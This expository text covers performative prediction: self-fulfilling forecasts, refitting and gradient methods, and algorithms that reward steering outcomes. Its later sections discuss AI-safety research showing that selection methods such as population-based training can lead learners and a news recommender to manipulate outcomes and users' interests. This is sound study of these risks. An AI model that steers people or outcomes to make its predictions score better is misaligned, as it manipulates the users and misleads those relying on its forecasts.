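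Sometimes no credence passes their test. Suppose Alice's boss is certain to promote her if her credence that she'll be promoted is below one half, and certain not to otherwise. Like the health ministry's forecaster, she is wrong whatever she believes. A consequentialist can at least recommend 50%, which has the lowest squared error. Konek and Levinstein accept that Alice cannot be rational in this case and attribute this to the world, whose "possible cruelty knows no bounds". They point out that the same problem can arise for actions, for instance if a machine detects people's preferences and always pays more for the button they like less.

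### Evidence without accuracy

*Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* (Carr 2017) reports that the philosopher James M. Joyce also judges the act and the belief separately. He draws an analogy with Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expected the player to leave a second, smaller prize behind. Causal decision theorists think the player should take both prizes, because the choice comes too late to affect what is in the box. But if someone offers the player a pill before the prediction that will make them take only the closed box, swallowing it is rational, even though the choice it leads to is irrational. Joyce likewise thinks it may be worth getting into the state of the yoga student who assigns 50% to success and 0% to failure, although the state itself is irrational.

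Carr replies that this doesn't work for a student in Bob's position, whose chance of doing a handstand equals her credence that she will. If she becomes certain of success, her belief obeys the laws of probability and is perfectly accurate, so nothing is wrong with the resulting state. One could criticise only how she became certain, but maximising accuracy recommends that step. Konek and Levinstein avoid this problem because they allow her any credence, including certainty.

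Carr thinks the student may reasonably stay at 50%. The student's evidence about how her confidence affects her chances does not favour success over failure. It would be strange if the same evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between. She may also know from experience that she tends to stay unsure in such situations. These are good reasons to think that 50% is permissible and that following the evidence can differ from being as accurate as possible.

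Carr sides with following the evidence but acknowledges a problem with the usual arguments for doing so. They rely on a formula that, for a student who starts at 50%, gives certainty of success an expected squared error of 0.5, the average of 0 if she succeeds and 1 if she fails. But she knows that if she were certain, she would succeed and her error would be zero. The formula rates certainty partly by its error in the case where she fails, even though she would not be certain in that case. Carr concludes that a desire for accuracy cannot justify the formula and that it needs a new justification, but does not offer one.

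Another of Carr's examples challenges the view that a fixed point is the rational answer. Suppose any credence makes the true chance 50 points higher or lower, except a credence of 79%, which makes the chance exactly 79%. Carr denies that the evidence supports 79%, even though it is the only credence that matches the chance it produces. However, a student with any other credence would know she was wrong by 50 points, so it is hard to see what else she could reasonably believe.

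### Saying what one does not believe

Emily has to deceive herself to take the bribe, but a forecaster only has to announce a number. The ticket site can announce 80% while believing, correctly, that the chance is 72.5%. Konek and Levinstein's argument gives no reason to criticise that belief. It doesn't rule out the announcement either, because an announcement is an act, and acts are good or bad because of what they cause. An objection to the announcement needs a different basis, such as the interests of fans who rely on it.

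Some philosophers would judge assertions by their consequences. The *Counterfactualism Handout*, which defends a relative of epistemic consequentialism, cites a 2023 proposal by Barnett that you may assert anything that would be likely enough to be true if you asserted it. If 90% is likely enough, the newspaper may announce that the bank will suffer a run, because the announcement would make a run 94.6% likely. The proposal's only test is whether the assertion would probably be true, so it gives the newspaper no reason to avoid causing a run.

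## Training procedures and where each one ends

When a lender retrains its model every quarter, its training procedure determines whether it ends at a stable forecast or the one with the lowest loss, even if it never chose between them. In the biased coin example with μ = 0.15 and ε = 0.25, a lender that only fits the data it has collected ends at the stable forecast of 70% for people with X = +1. If it also accounts for how each model changes the data, it ends at 80%, the forecast with the lowest loss.

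### Refitting to the latest data

In repeated risk minimisation, the lender deploys a model, collects the data that result, fits the best model to those data and deploys that one. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied it as an idealised form of the retraining that companies already do when their data shift. In the notation used earlier, each new model is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\varphi}\ \mathrm{DPR}(\theta_t,\varphi).$$

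In the coin example, each refit replaces the weight θ with μ + εθ, which is 0.15 + 0.25θ. If the first model forecasts 50% for everyone, the forecasts for people with X = +1 go from 50% to 65%, 68.75%, then 69.7%, and converge to 70%, with each refit closing three quarters of the remaining gap.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that refitting converges to a single stable model, wherever it starts, if

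$$\rho=\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}<1.$$

Here ε is the sensitivity and γ is the strong convexity from the earlier bound. The new quantity, the smoothness β, limits how fast the gradient (the rate at which the loss changes with the parameters) can change as the data vary.

Suppose two successive models differ by d. Their data differ by at most εd, so the gradient at any given point differs by at most βεd. The gradient was zero at the old best fit, so on the new data it is at most βεd there. Strong convexity makes the gradient rise by at least γ per unit of distance, so the new best fit is at most βεd/γ away. Each change of model is therefore at most ρ = βε/γ times the previous one, and if ρ is below 1 the changes shrink to zero.

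For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so ρ is 0.25 and two refits are enough to cut the distance to a tenth. The same reduction can take 22 refits if ρ is 0.9 and 230 if ρ is 0.99. A lender that waits a year for repayment data before each refit could not complete either number.

The condition is easier to meet when the model influences only some of the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) covers the case where part of the data comes from a source the model does not affect, though that source may drift on its own. If at least half of the data always comes from that source, the condition for refitting allows twice the sensitivity.

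Refitting needs fresh data from each deployed model but no knowledge of how people respond. It may need a lot of data, since in the 2020 paper's guarantee for finite samples, the number of cases per round grows exponentially with the number of features. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) reduces the effect of sampling noise by letting the models settle for a few rounds and then averaging the later ones, but the method still requires ρ below 1.

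This procedure does not reward steering future outcomes to make them easier to predict, because each refit compares all the models on the same data. The refits can still change outcomes a great deal. In the first bank run example, where forecasts of about 2%, 50% and 98% would all come true, the starting forecast determines whether the bank survives. A newspaper that starts at 40% and keeps refitting will print 36%, 30%, 23%, 15%, 8%, 4% and then 2%. If it starts at 60%, it will climb to 98% in steps of the same size.

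### When refitting fails

Suppose businesses raise prices by one point plus ε times the inflation forecast. If ε is 0.5, a forecaster who starts at zero and keeps refitting announces 0%, 1%, 1.5%, 1.75% and approaches 2%, which is correct. If ε is 1, the forecasts rise by a point each time and never settle, because no correct forecast exists. If ε is 2, they run 0%, 1%, 3%, 7%, 15%. The correct forecast is then −1%, but refitting moves away from it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues used this formula to show that convergence can fail as soon as ρ reaches 1.

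They also showed that repeated refitting may never settle if the loss has no curvature, however weakly the predictions influence the outcome. In their example, the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and deploying θ sets y to εθ. If y is even slightly positive, the best fit is θ = −1. That makes y negative, so the next best fit is θ = 1, and the refits alternate between −1 and 1 forever.

Thresholds cause the same alternation, for example when the health ministry that closes schools at a 50% forecast refits to its latest data. After it announces 20%, schools stay open and outbreaks occur 80% of the time, so it announces 80%. Schools then close, outbreaks occur 20% of the time, and it announces 20% again.

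In all these failures, each model fits its training data well but does badly in use. The lender can detect the problem by plotting the successive models, which jump back and forth or drift steadily instead of getting closer together.

Refitting can converge even when ρ is above 1, because ρ is a worst case over all pairs of models. In the election example, the sensitivity reaches 1.6 only at extreme forecasts. Near the correct forecast of about 78%, a one-point rise in the forecast lowers the favourite's chance by about 0.9 points, so refitting converges. A pollster who starts at 90% would then announce 64%, 87%, 68% and 85%. Getting within one point of the correct forecast would take 20 refits, each requiring another election with the same voters.

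A lender could bring ρ below 1 by adding a penalty on large weights, which gives the loss more curvature. In the coin example, adding θ² to the loss halves ρ to 0.125, but the refits then settle on a forecast of 58.6% when the true rate is 67.1%. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that this kind of penalty can eliminate the desirable stable models.

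When ρ is even slightly above 1, finding just one approximately stable model is, in general, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Computer scientists doubt that any fast algorithm exists for that problem, so a cleverer training method is unlikely to find a stable model efficiently in every case. This is true even for squared error and data that shift linearly with the model. A separate proof shows that any method based on refitting can need exponentially many refits. The difficulty comes from having many parameters. For a single forecast with a continuous response, a forecaster can find a fixed point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

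### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues tested refitting on real loan data with simulated applicant responses. They used 18,357 borrowers from a public credit dataset, about 45% of whom had defaulted, with ten features each. Applicants could change three features: their number of open credit lines, the share of available credit they used, and their number of real estate loans. After each deployment, every applicant shifted these features by −εθ, the best response described earlier. Their default outcomes did not change.

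The lender used logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with a small penalty on large weights to make the loss strongly convex. The researchers treated the dataset as the whole population, so there was no sampling error.

Refitting converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged for large ones. In a version with only two features, the researchers could also plot the loss of every model on the data it would produce. Refitting ended close to the lowest point of this plot when ε was small, but oscillated without settling when ε was large.

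Training converged in some cases where the theory did not guarantee it. The researchers calculated that only the smallest sensitivity they tested, ε = 0.01, met the condition for refitting. None of the values met the 2020 paper's stricter condition for updating the model by small steps, but small steps also converged when ε was small.

The experiment is good evidence that the mathematics describes what the algorithm does, but weak evidence about lending, where applicants rarely know θ. The simulation also could not produce a self-fulfilling prediction of default, because no applicant's outcome changed.

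### Small steps and the missing term

Instead of refitting completely, the lender can move the model a little in the direction that lowers the loss on the latest data. This is repeated gradient descent:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z;\theta_t)\big],$$

where η is the step size. On the coin, the expected gradient is 2(θ − μ − εθ), or 1.5θ − 0.3. It is zero at θ = 0.2, so the forecasts end at 70% again.

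The gradient of the performative risk differs from this one by an added term, −2εθ, which is the part of the change in loss that comes from the change in outcomes. For the coin, the performative gradient is θ − 0.3, which is zero at θ = 0.3. At the stable model the added term is −0.1, so raising θ slightly would lower the loss, even though it would make the forecast less accurate on the existing data.

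The general formula, which Kehrenberg and colleagues set out in their survey, splits the same way. If p_θ(z) is the probability of seeing the data point z after deploying θ, then

$$\nabla \mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z;\theta)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z)\big].$$

The first term of the gradient improves the fit to the data. The second moves the data towards cases with a low loss, so it rewards steering. Repeated gradient descent uses only the first term.

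Programmers call this kind of omission a stop-gradient. They usually add one deliberately, by marking a quantity to be treated as a constant when the software calculates derivatives. A lender that trains on recorded outcomes gets one automatically, because the outcomes enter the program as fixed numbers and the program cannot calculate how a different model would have changed them. The individual updates then don't reward the model for steering outcomes, but the lender can reintroduce that reward by training several models and keeping whichever scores best in use.

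Small steps can converge where full refits have trouble converging. In the election example, a step size of 0.25 moves the forecast halfway to the latest observed rate. These halfway steps cancel the overshooting, so the pollster who started at 90% would announce 77.2% next and then 77.7%, which is almost exactly right. However, the general guarantee is no better than for refitting. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) proved that suitably small steps converge whenever ρ is below 1 and can fail when it is 1 or more.

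#### Redeploying at once or later

In practice the lender sees borrowers one at a time after each deployment, not the whole distribution, and has to decide how often to replace the model in use. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues compared two schedules. Under greedy deployment, the lender updates the model after every case and deploys it immediately. Under lazy deployment, it makes many updates, one per case, before deploying the result.

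Greedy and lazy deployment both reach the stable model if ρ is below 1. With greedy deployment, the guaranteed error falls in proportion to 1/k after k deployments, the usual rate for this kind of training when predictions don't affect the data. Cutting that error to a hundredth therefore takes a hundred times as many deployments and a hundred times as much data. With lazy deployment, the lender can make fewer deployments by using more data. On one schedule the theorem allows, the same improvement takes ten times as many deployments and around 1,600 times as much data.

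In their experiments, greedy deployment generally did better when the model's influence was weak, and lazy deployment when it was strong. The choice also depends on how hard it is to deploy a new model compared with collecting more data. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, observe that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but replace its model only a few dozen times a year.

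Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues also describe a case where leaving out the second term does no harm. Suppose a trip normally takes 30 minutes and rain would add 12, but each minute the forecast adds to the usual 30 keeps enough drivers away to shorten the trip by half a minute. The stable forecast for a rainy day is then 38 minutes. It also has the lowest loss, because the forecast changes the average travel time but not how predictable the travel time is, so steering drivers with a different forecast would not improve accuracy.

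### Stability whatever the response

The results so far assume that people respond weakly and smoothly to predictions, which is not true of schools and doctors who act on thresholds. In February 2026, Farina and Perdomo proved that many ordinary algorithms lead to the stable random mixtures described earlier even without this assumption.

Their result uses the idea of regret from online learning, the study of algorithms that choose a model, see some data and choose again. After T rounds, regret is the total loss of the models the learner used, minus the total loss of the best single model on the same data:

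$$\mathrm{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(z_t;\theta_t)-\min_{\theta}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(z_t;\theta).$$

An algorithm has no regret if this total grows more slowly than T, so the average per round goes to zero. Gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps has no regret when the loss is convex in the parameters, meaning the loss never curves downwards.

Farina and Perdomo showed that if the deployer keeps all T models and picks one at random each time, no single model would beat this random choice by more than Regret_T/T in expected loss on the resulting data. The proof uses a long-known property of these algorithms: their guarantees hold even if an opponent chooses each round's data after seeing the model, so they also hold when a population responds to the model. The losses the deployer observes differ from their expected values only by random noise, which averages out.

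Suppose the health ministry refits to all past data by announcing the average of every outbreak rate it has seen so far, and it covers so many districts that each observed rate equals the true probability. If it starts at 50%, its forecasts run 50%, 20%, 50%, 40%, 50%, 44%, 50%, 46%. They approach the mixture of 50% and just under 50% described earlier, whereas refitting to the latest data alone makes the forecasts alternate between 20% and 80% forever. On the coin, both methods end at 70%, but refitting to all past data gets there more slowly. Its forecasts begin 50%, 65%, 66.9%, 67.7%.

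The deployer can check the result from its own records by finding the best single model for all the data collected so far and calculating how much lower that model's loss would have been. This comparison holds the data fixed, so steering earns no reward.

The same proof covers several companies whose models affect the same people. Earlier guarantees for this setting had conditions that became stricter with each additional company. With four similar companies, each one's ρ had to be below 0.5, and with a hundred, below 0.1. Farina and Perdomo require only that each company use a no-regret algorithm. They also cover populations that respond to the whole history of models, but in that case the guarantee applies to the sequence of models the deployer used, not to a mixture it could use from then on.

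This method requires randomness and many deployments. For a general convex loss, making the mixture a hundred times closer to stable takes up to 10,000 times as many deployments. A later paper by Farina and Perdomo, from September 2026, gives an algorithm that needs far fewer. After each deployment, the algorithm uses the average gradient to discard a large part of the remaining range of parameters, much as someone guessing a number discards half the range after each answer. It then calculates how to weight the models it has tried. The number of deployments grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the logarithm of the required precision, so tightening the tolerance from 1% to 0.01% only about doubles it. Farina and Perdomo also proved that no algorithm can do much better at high precision.

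They also showed that the deployer doesn't need randomness if the loss is strongly convex and smooth and ρ is at most 1, because the average of the mixture's parameters is then itself a stable model. This holds even when ρ is exactly 1, as long as the parameters have a limited range. The result is the first guarantee at that value for a deployer who sees only a finite sample of data from each model.

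Neither paper removes the need for a convex loss. The September paper includes a loss that curves downwards, for which every possible mixture leaves room for a substantial improvement. A neural network's loss is also not convex in its parameters, and Kehrenberg and colleagues describe two partial answers to this problem. Li and Wai proved that gradient methods still reach models where the first term of the gradient is small, which is weaker than stability. Mofakhami and colleagues measured both influence and curvature through a model's predictions instead of its parameters. Squared error is convex in the prediction even when a neural network makes that prediction, so refitting can converge under their conditions.

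### Estimating the missing term

A deployer who wants the lowest performative risk has to put the second term of the gradient back. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) proposed an algorithm, PerfGD, that estimates this term from the deployments. PerfGD starts with a few steps of repeated gradient descent. It then compares the data collected under recent models to estimate how the distribution changes with the parameters, and uses both terms from then on.

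On the coin, the first two forecasts for people with X = +1 are 50% and 57.5%, and the event rates are 65% and about 66.9%. The rate rose by a quarter as much as the forecast, so the algorithm estimates ε as 0.25 and adds the missing −2εθ to the gradient. With a step size of 0.25 and enough data to ignore sampling noise, the procedures compare as follows:

| Deployment | Full refit | Gradient step, second term omitted | Gradient step, second term included |
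|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| 3 | 68.8% | 62.2% | 63.1% |
| 4 | 69.7% | 65.1% | 67.3% |
| 5 | 69.9% | 66.9% | 70.5% |
| 6 | 70.0% | 68.1% | 72.9% |
| Eventually | 70% | 70% | 80% |

With both terms, the forecast passes the correct value at the fifth deployment. Each later step makes the forecast less accurate and the outcome more predictable.

To use the algorithm, the deployer has to know the general form of the distribution, such as a mixture of bell curves whose centres depend on the model, and be able to estimate its changing parts from samples. Those estimates can be very noisy when successive models are similar. Estimating the coin's ε to within about a fifth takes some 7,900 people with X = +1 under each model when the forecasts are 50% and 65%. It takes about 1.7 million when they are 70% and 71%, because the event rates then differ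 by only a quarter of a point.

When people respond slowly, an early comparison captures only part of the effect. Izzo and colleagues later extended the method to this case by also estimating how each period's data depend on the previous period's.

Gradient descent can also stop at a model that is better than similar models but not the best overall. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that step-by-step methods are sure to find the optimum only if the performative risk is convex. In the second bank run example, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would come true, a newspaper that starts at 10% and follows the full gradient ends at about 3%. If it starts at 90%, it ends by announcing that a run is certain, which has a lower loss but is worse for the depositors. A newspaper that has stopped at 3% sees nothing in its recent data to suggest that a lower loss exists.

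### Fitting the response first

The deployer can instead learn the whole distribution map and then search it on a computer. Miller and colleagues worked this out for cases where deploying a model shifts every data point by an amount proportional to the parameters, like the applicants in the credit simulation. In the first stage, the deployer tries a varied set of models and estimates the shift M by regression. It also deploys a model with all weights at zero, which shifts nothing, to collect undisturbed data points z_j. In the second stage it chooses

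$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\ell\big(z_j+\hat M\theta;\ \theta\big).$$

The parameters affect both the prediction and the data here, so the search rewards steering. It also needs no further deployments. In the coin example, one model that forecasts 50% and another that forecasts 70% are enough to determine μ and ε, and minimising the resulting risk gives 80%. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, this approach converged much faster than repeated gradient descent in Miller and colleagues' experiments, though it had the advantage of assuming the correct form for the response.

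Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, studied what happens when the assumed form of the distribution map is wrong. Their procedure deploys models at random from a wide range, fits a chosen family of distribution maps to the results and optimises through the fitted map. The family need not contain the true map. The estimated risk can be wrong because data are limited (statistical error) or because no map in the family matches reality (misspecification error). If the two errors together put the estimated risk of every model off by at most e, the chosen model's true risk is at most 2e above the optimum, because the estimate may be up to e too low for the chosen model and up to e too high for the best one.

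Lin and Zrnic argue that a wrong but simple map is often worth using. In the election example, whether it helps depends on the trial forecasts used to fit it. The true response is curved, but suppose the pollster fits a straight line. If the pollster fits it to trial forecasts of 60% and 80%, the published forecast will be about 70%, almost exactly the optimum, with a loss of 0.156. If the trial forecasts are 50% and 60%, where voters barely react, the pollster will publish about 80% and have a loss of 0.188, which is worse than the 0.173 for an honest forecast.

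This failure is easy to see after deployment, because the second line implies that the favourite will win 85% of the time after an 80% forecast, and the true figure is 75%. So a deployer who optimises through a fitted map should record what the map predicts for the new model and compare it with what happens. Another precaution, which Kehrenberg and colleagues attribute to Xue and Sun, is to choose the model with the lowest loss under the worst response reasonably close to the fitted one.

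### Ruling out models with bandit methods

Bandit algorithms are named after slot machines. A gambler who doesn't know which machine pays best has to divide the money between trying machines and playing the best one found so far. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) treats each model as a machine whose payout depends on its performative risk. Regret is the difference between a deployed model's risk and the lowest possible risk. Each model's risk is measured on the data that model would produce, so minimizing regret rewards steering.

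A standard bandit algorithm sees only the payout of the machine it tried. A lender sees much more. The data from one deployed model θ′ let it calculate the loss of every other model on those data, so the only thing it doesn't know is how far the data would move. That uncertainty has a limit:

$$\big|\mathrm{PR}(\theta)-\mathrm{DPR}(\theta',\theta)\big|\le L_z\,\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert,$$

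where L_z is again the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data.

In the coin example, suppose the lender has deployed the stable model, which has a weight of 0.2 and a loss of 0.21. On the same data, a model with weight θ has a loss of 0.21 + (θ − 0.2)². Deploying that model would shift the data, but the shift could lower its loss by at most 0.25 × |θ − 0.2|, so any model more than 0.25 away must have a higher loss than the stable one. This single deployment rules out every weight below −0.05 or above 0.45, half of the possible range. The lender then tries the remaining models in the same way and approaches 0.3, the forecast of 80%.

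The method doesn't require a convex loss or a known form of response, so it cannot get stuck at a local optimum. It does require an upper limit on the sensitivity, ε. If the lender set this limit too low, at 0.05, it would discard all weights outside 0.15 to 0.25, including the optimum. It would never deploy the discarded models, so it might never discover the mistake. A model with many parameters may also require many more deployments, because there are far more distinct models to rule out.

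No known result for the optimum is as general as the no-regret result for stability. Farina and Perdomo wrote in September 2026 that every known algorithm for reaching the optimum makes significant simplifying assumptions about how people respond. This may be partly because the problem is inherently hard. Finding the optimum in strategic classification was already known to be intractable in general, and Anagnostides and colleagues proved that it can be hard even to find a classifier that the lender cannot improve by changing its decision for one kind of applicant.

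## Whether ordinary training learns to steer

The ticket site lowers its expected loss by announcing 80% instead of 70%, but its model will learn to do this only if training favours 80%, and the most common kind of training favours 70%.

### Learning from past data

Most predictors learn from records of past events. Suppose the site trains a model on last year's concerts, 70% of which sold out. The model's forecasts can't change that figure. On these records a forecast of 70% scores better than one of 80%, so training moves the model towards 70%.

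The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls this "postdiction" in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), because the model guesses something that has already happened. Language models begin their training this way, learning to guess the next word of a text somebody has already written, so their guesses can't change that word.

A model trained by gradient descent on the results of its own live forecasts usually gets no reward for steering either, because the standard gradient treats the outcomes as fixed. The commenter interstice made this point in 2019 under an earlier post by Byrnes, *Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions*. Suppose a system predicts that the EU will pass potato laws, and the EU passes corn laws instead. The update makes the system more likely to predict "corn" next time, even if potato laws would have made later news easier to predict.

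The way the software calculates each update also matters. Ordinary training uses backpropagation, which calculates how each parameter affects the loss through the model's own operations. A developer could instead change a parameter slightly, rerun everything and check whether the loss falls. As Byrnes's 2021 post explains, this trial-and-error method would keep any change that lowered the loss, including one that did so by interfering with the answer.

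### How training can come to reward steering

In reinforcement learning, the model tries different outputs, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more frequent, regardless of why they succeeded. Suppose the site's model announces 70% before some concerts and 80% before others. Its average error will be 0.210 when it announces 70% and 0.205 when it announces 80%, so given enough concerts, it will learn to announce 80%.

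The model would need many concerts to learn to steer, because the score for a single concert depends mostly on whether it happened to sell out. For the difference of 0.005 to reach twice its standard error, the model would have to make each forecast about 17,000 times. If fans responded three times as strongly, announcing certainty would cut the error from 0.21 to 0.075, and about 23 concerts per forecast would be enough. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to steer quickly when forecasts strongly affect outcomes, but may never do so when the effect is weak.

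Developers can also reward steering by choosing among finished models. Suppose a company trains twenty models on past concerts and uses each in a different city. Random differences in training make some models' predictions more extreme than others'. If the company keeps the model with the lowest error in live use, it will tend to keep one that exaggerates, even though the gradients in training did not reward exaggeration.

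Tuning a single hyperparameter, a setting that ordinary training does not adjust, can have the same effect. Suppose the site corrects for over- or underconfidence by multiplying each forecast's distance from 50% by an adjustable factor. For a model that outputs 70%, the best factor on last year's records is 1. If engineers tune the factor on live scores instead, the best value is 1.5, which turns 70% into 80%. The engineers might well believe they had corrected an underconfident model.

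A model might also steer without any live feedback in training, if it had learned to pursue accuracy as a goal and chose whichever output it expected to score best. On past data, where predictions can't change the outcomes, it would give the same answers as a model that simply reports probabilities, so training wouldn't favour either one. The two would behave differently only after deployment. This is a hypothesis, whereas researchers have tested selection and trial and error directly.

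### The experiments of Krueger, Maharaj and Leike

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether selection can produce learners that steer even when their own training does not account for it. They call an incentive hidden if steering would improve a learner's performance but the learner would not discover this even with unlimited training. They worried that a developer could reveal a hidden incentive by changing the learning algorithm, without changing the performance measure.

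The change they studied most was population-based training, a common way of tuning hyperparameters that trains many learners in parallel. After a set number of steps, called the interval, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts every learner's hyperparameters. Because it copies the learners' parameters as well as their hyperparameters, it can select directly for behaviour that improves later performance.

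They built two very simple "unit tests", in which a learner that could discover the incentive would almost certainly act on it. In the supervised test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best predictions are both zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other number has no variance at the next step. The loss is the sum of the squared errors, so predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes the other number's whole variance from the loss at the next step. Gradient descent reduces only the current loss, so it moves both predictions towards zero.

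The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. The researchers set the learner to maximise only its immediate reward, so it passes the test by defecting. Cooperation represents steering here, because a learner that cooperates accepts a lower reward now to make its future situation easier.

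The standard learners in both tests often acted on the hidden incentive when population-based training was used, but almost never did otherwise. The effect was strongest in large populations (the researchers tried 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and with short intervals between rounds of selection. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that acts to improve its future performance, and short intervals give selection more chances to copy that learner.

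Some learners cooperated even when selection happened after every step, so a longer time horizon cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favours cooperators because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, and so is already receiving the benefit. To separate the two mechanisms, they replaced population-based training with an outer algorithm that maximised total reward over the interval. Learners then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step.

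The correlation can cause failures without any selection. Q-learning estimates the average reward of each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. A Q-learner that switches from cooperating to defecting gains half a point once, then loses half a point at every step until its estimate for defecting falls low enough that it switches back. In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learners mostly cooperated, although they too were meant to maximise only immediate reward. In longer runs, this behaviour persisted for 50,000 steps. But it appeared only when each learner started in the favourable state with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. With an ordinary start, the learners always defected.

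#### Swapping learners between environments

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that makes the next step easier then benefits whichever learner arrives next, so it gains no selection advantage itself.

Context swapping reduced steering almost to the level of ordinary training in both unit tests, except in small populations with very short intervals between selections. With 10 learners and selection after every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. No Q-learner with context swapping ended up mostly cooperating.

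#### The news recommender

The third experiment simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and a small neural network predicts which article the user will click and puts an article at the top of the page. That type of user then becomes more interested in the top article's type, and more or less likely to return depending on how much the article interested them. The network can become more accurate by learning what users like, changing what they like, or changing which users come back.

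The researchers ran 20 trials, each with 20 networks, and repeated them with population-based training, which copied the most accurate networks every ten steps. Accuracy rose faster with this selection, but users' interests also changed sooner and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and typically narrowed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

The researchers built the simulation so that users changed even without selection, so the relevant evidence is any change beyond that. At the same level of accuracy, population-based training changed users more than ordinary training did only when accuracy was above 60%, and changed them less when accuracy was low. The researchers concluded that only fairly capable networks could exploit the incentive. That is plausible, but accuracy is an imperfect measure of capability here, because a network whose users have converged on one type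 will be accurate partly for that reason.

Context swapping did not help here. With population-based training, the amount of change stayed about the same, and without it, swapping mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies of the site become less alike over time, so the best predictions for one copy no longer suit the next. The effect of selection also depended on the settings, appearing when the site began with a nearly even mix of users and the mix changed faster than individual interests did.

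These experiments are good early evidence that the way developers select models can reveal an incentive that gradient training hides. They do not show how often this happens in practice, since steering took little effort and was easy to find in all three environments. Later evidence also comes from toy settings. In one, predictors that forecast the results of several possible actions learned to manipulate which one was chosen, like the forecaster in the advertising example.

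### Whether a predictor has to model itself

None of these learners needed a self-model, meaning a representation of itself as a predictor. In 2018 and 2019, people on online AI safety forums debated whether a more capable predictor would need one to produce self-fulfilling forecasts.

The best argument that ordinary training would not teach a predictor to steer is that choosing a forecast for its effects takes an extra step. A pollster who expects the favourite to win with 90% probability can publish that figure without considering how voters will react. To arrive at 78%, the forecast that stays correct once published, the pollster has to consider the effect of publishing it. A predictor trained on a fixed dataset gets no practice at this. The data might include reports of its own past forecasts, but it would treat them like any other facts about the world. It also can't use its next forecast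 as evidence, because it has not made that forecast yet.

The best reply is that a capable predictor would learn a model of itself anyway. If its forecasts affect events, it has to anticipate its own forecasts to predict those events well. Reusing the machinery that already produces the forecasts is simpler than learning a separate description of itself, and training tends to favour simple solutions. Researchers have since found that some large language models can predict their own answers better than another model trained on the same facts can. This makes the reply more plausible, although anticipating an answer is different from choosing it for its effects.

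Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about training. People who doubted that steering would appear were imagining a model trained on a fixed dataset, while their opponents were imagining one that makes live forecasts and learns from the outcomes. In the second case, a model that accounts for its own influence could do better than one that doesn't. Both sides could be right about the case they had in mind.

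Byrnes's 2019 post described how a system might steer by mistake. The system completes the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is", and researchers then give it articles about the material it named. Suppose articles about pyrite are usually confusing and articles about hematite are clear. A system that judges each answer by how plausible the whole sequence of answer and articles looks might choose hematite because its articles are easier to predict.

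Interstice replied that this would be illogical. If naming pyrite guarantees articles about pyrite, a system with consistent probabilities would not treat confusing articles as evidence against pyrite. Byrnes accepted this but thought that practical systems, like people, might make the error anyway. By 2021 he saw it as one of many reasoning errors that would probably fade as a system learned.

#### Drifting without a self-model

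John Maxwell argued in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019) that a predictor can reach a fixed point without modelling itself. It might treat some other forecaster as always right, and revise its picture of the future until that forecaster's prediction agrees with the resulting events. Maxwell later conceded that this would not always happen. In his simpler example, people keep asking the same question until the answers stop changing, which amounts to repeated refitting.

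People who follow a predictor's forecasts can also become more regular in their behaviour, even if they don't intend to and the forecasts aren't chosen to influence them. Suppose a commuter cycles to work on 60% of days, so an app that predicts the more common choice is right 60% of the time. The commuter begins to trust the app, following its prediction with a probability equal to its recent accuracy and otherwise deciding as before. The app's accuracy rises to 84%, then 94%, then 97%, and eventually the commuter cycles every day.

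In the financial version in Byrnes's 2021 post, investors secretly watch a model's predictions of share prices. When the model repeatedly predicts a rise that doesn't happen, they decide the share is underpriced and buy it, which raises the price. When it predicts a fall, they do nothing. Its predictions of a rise therefore come true more often than its predictions of a fall, and it gradually stops predicting falls.

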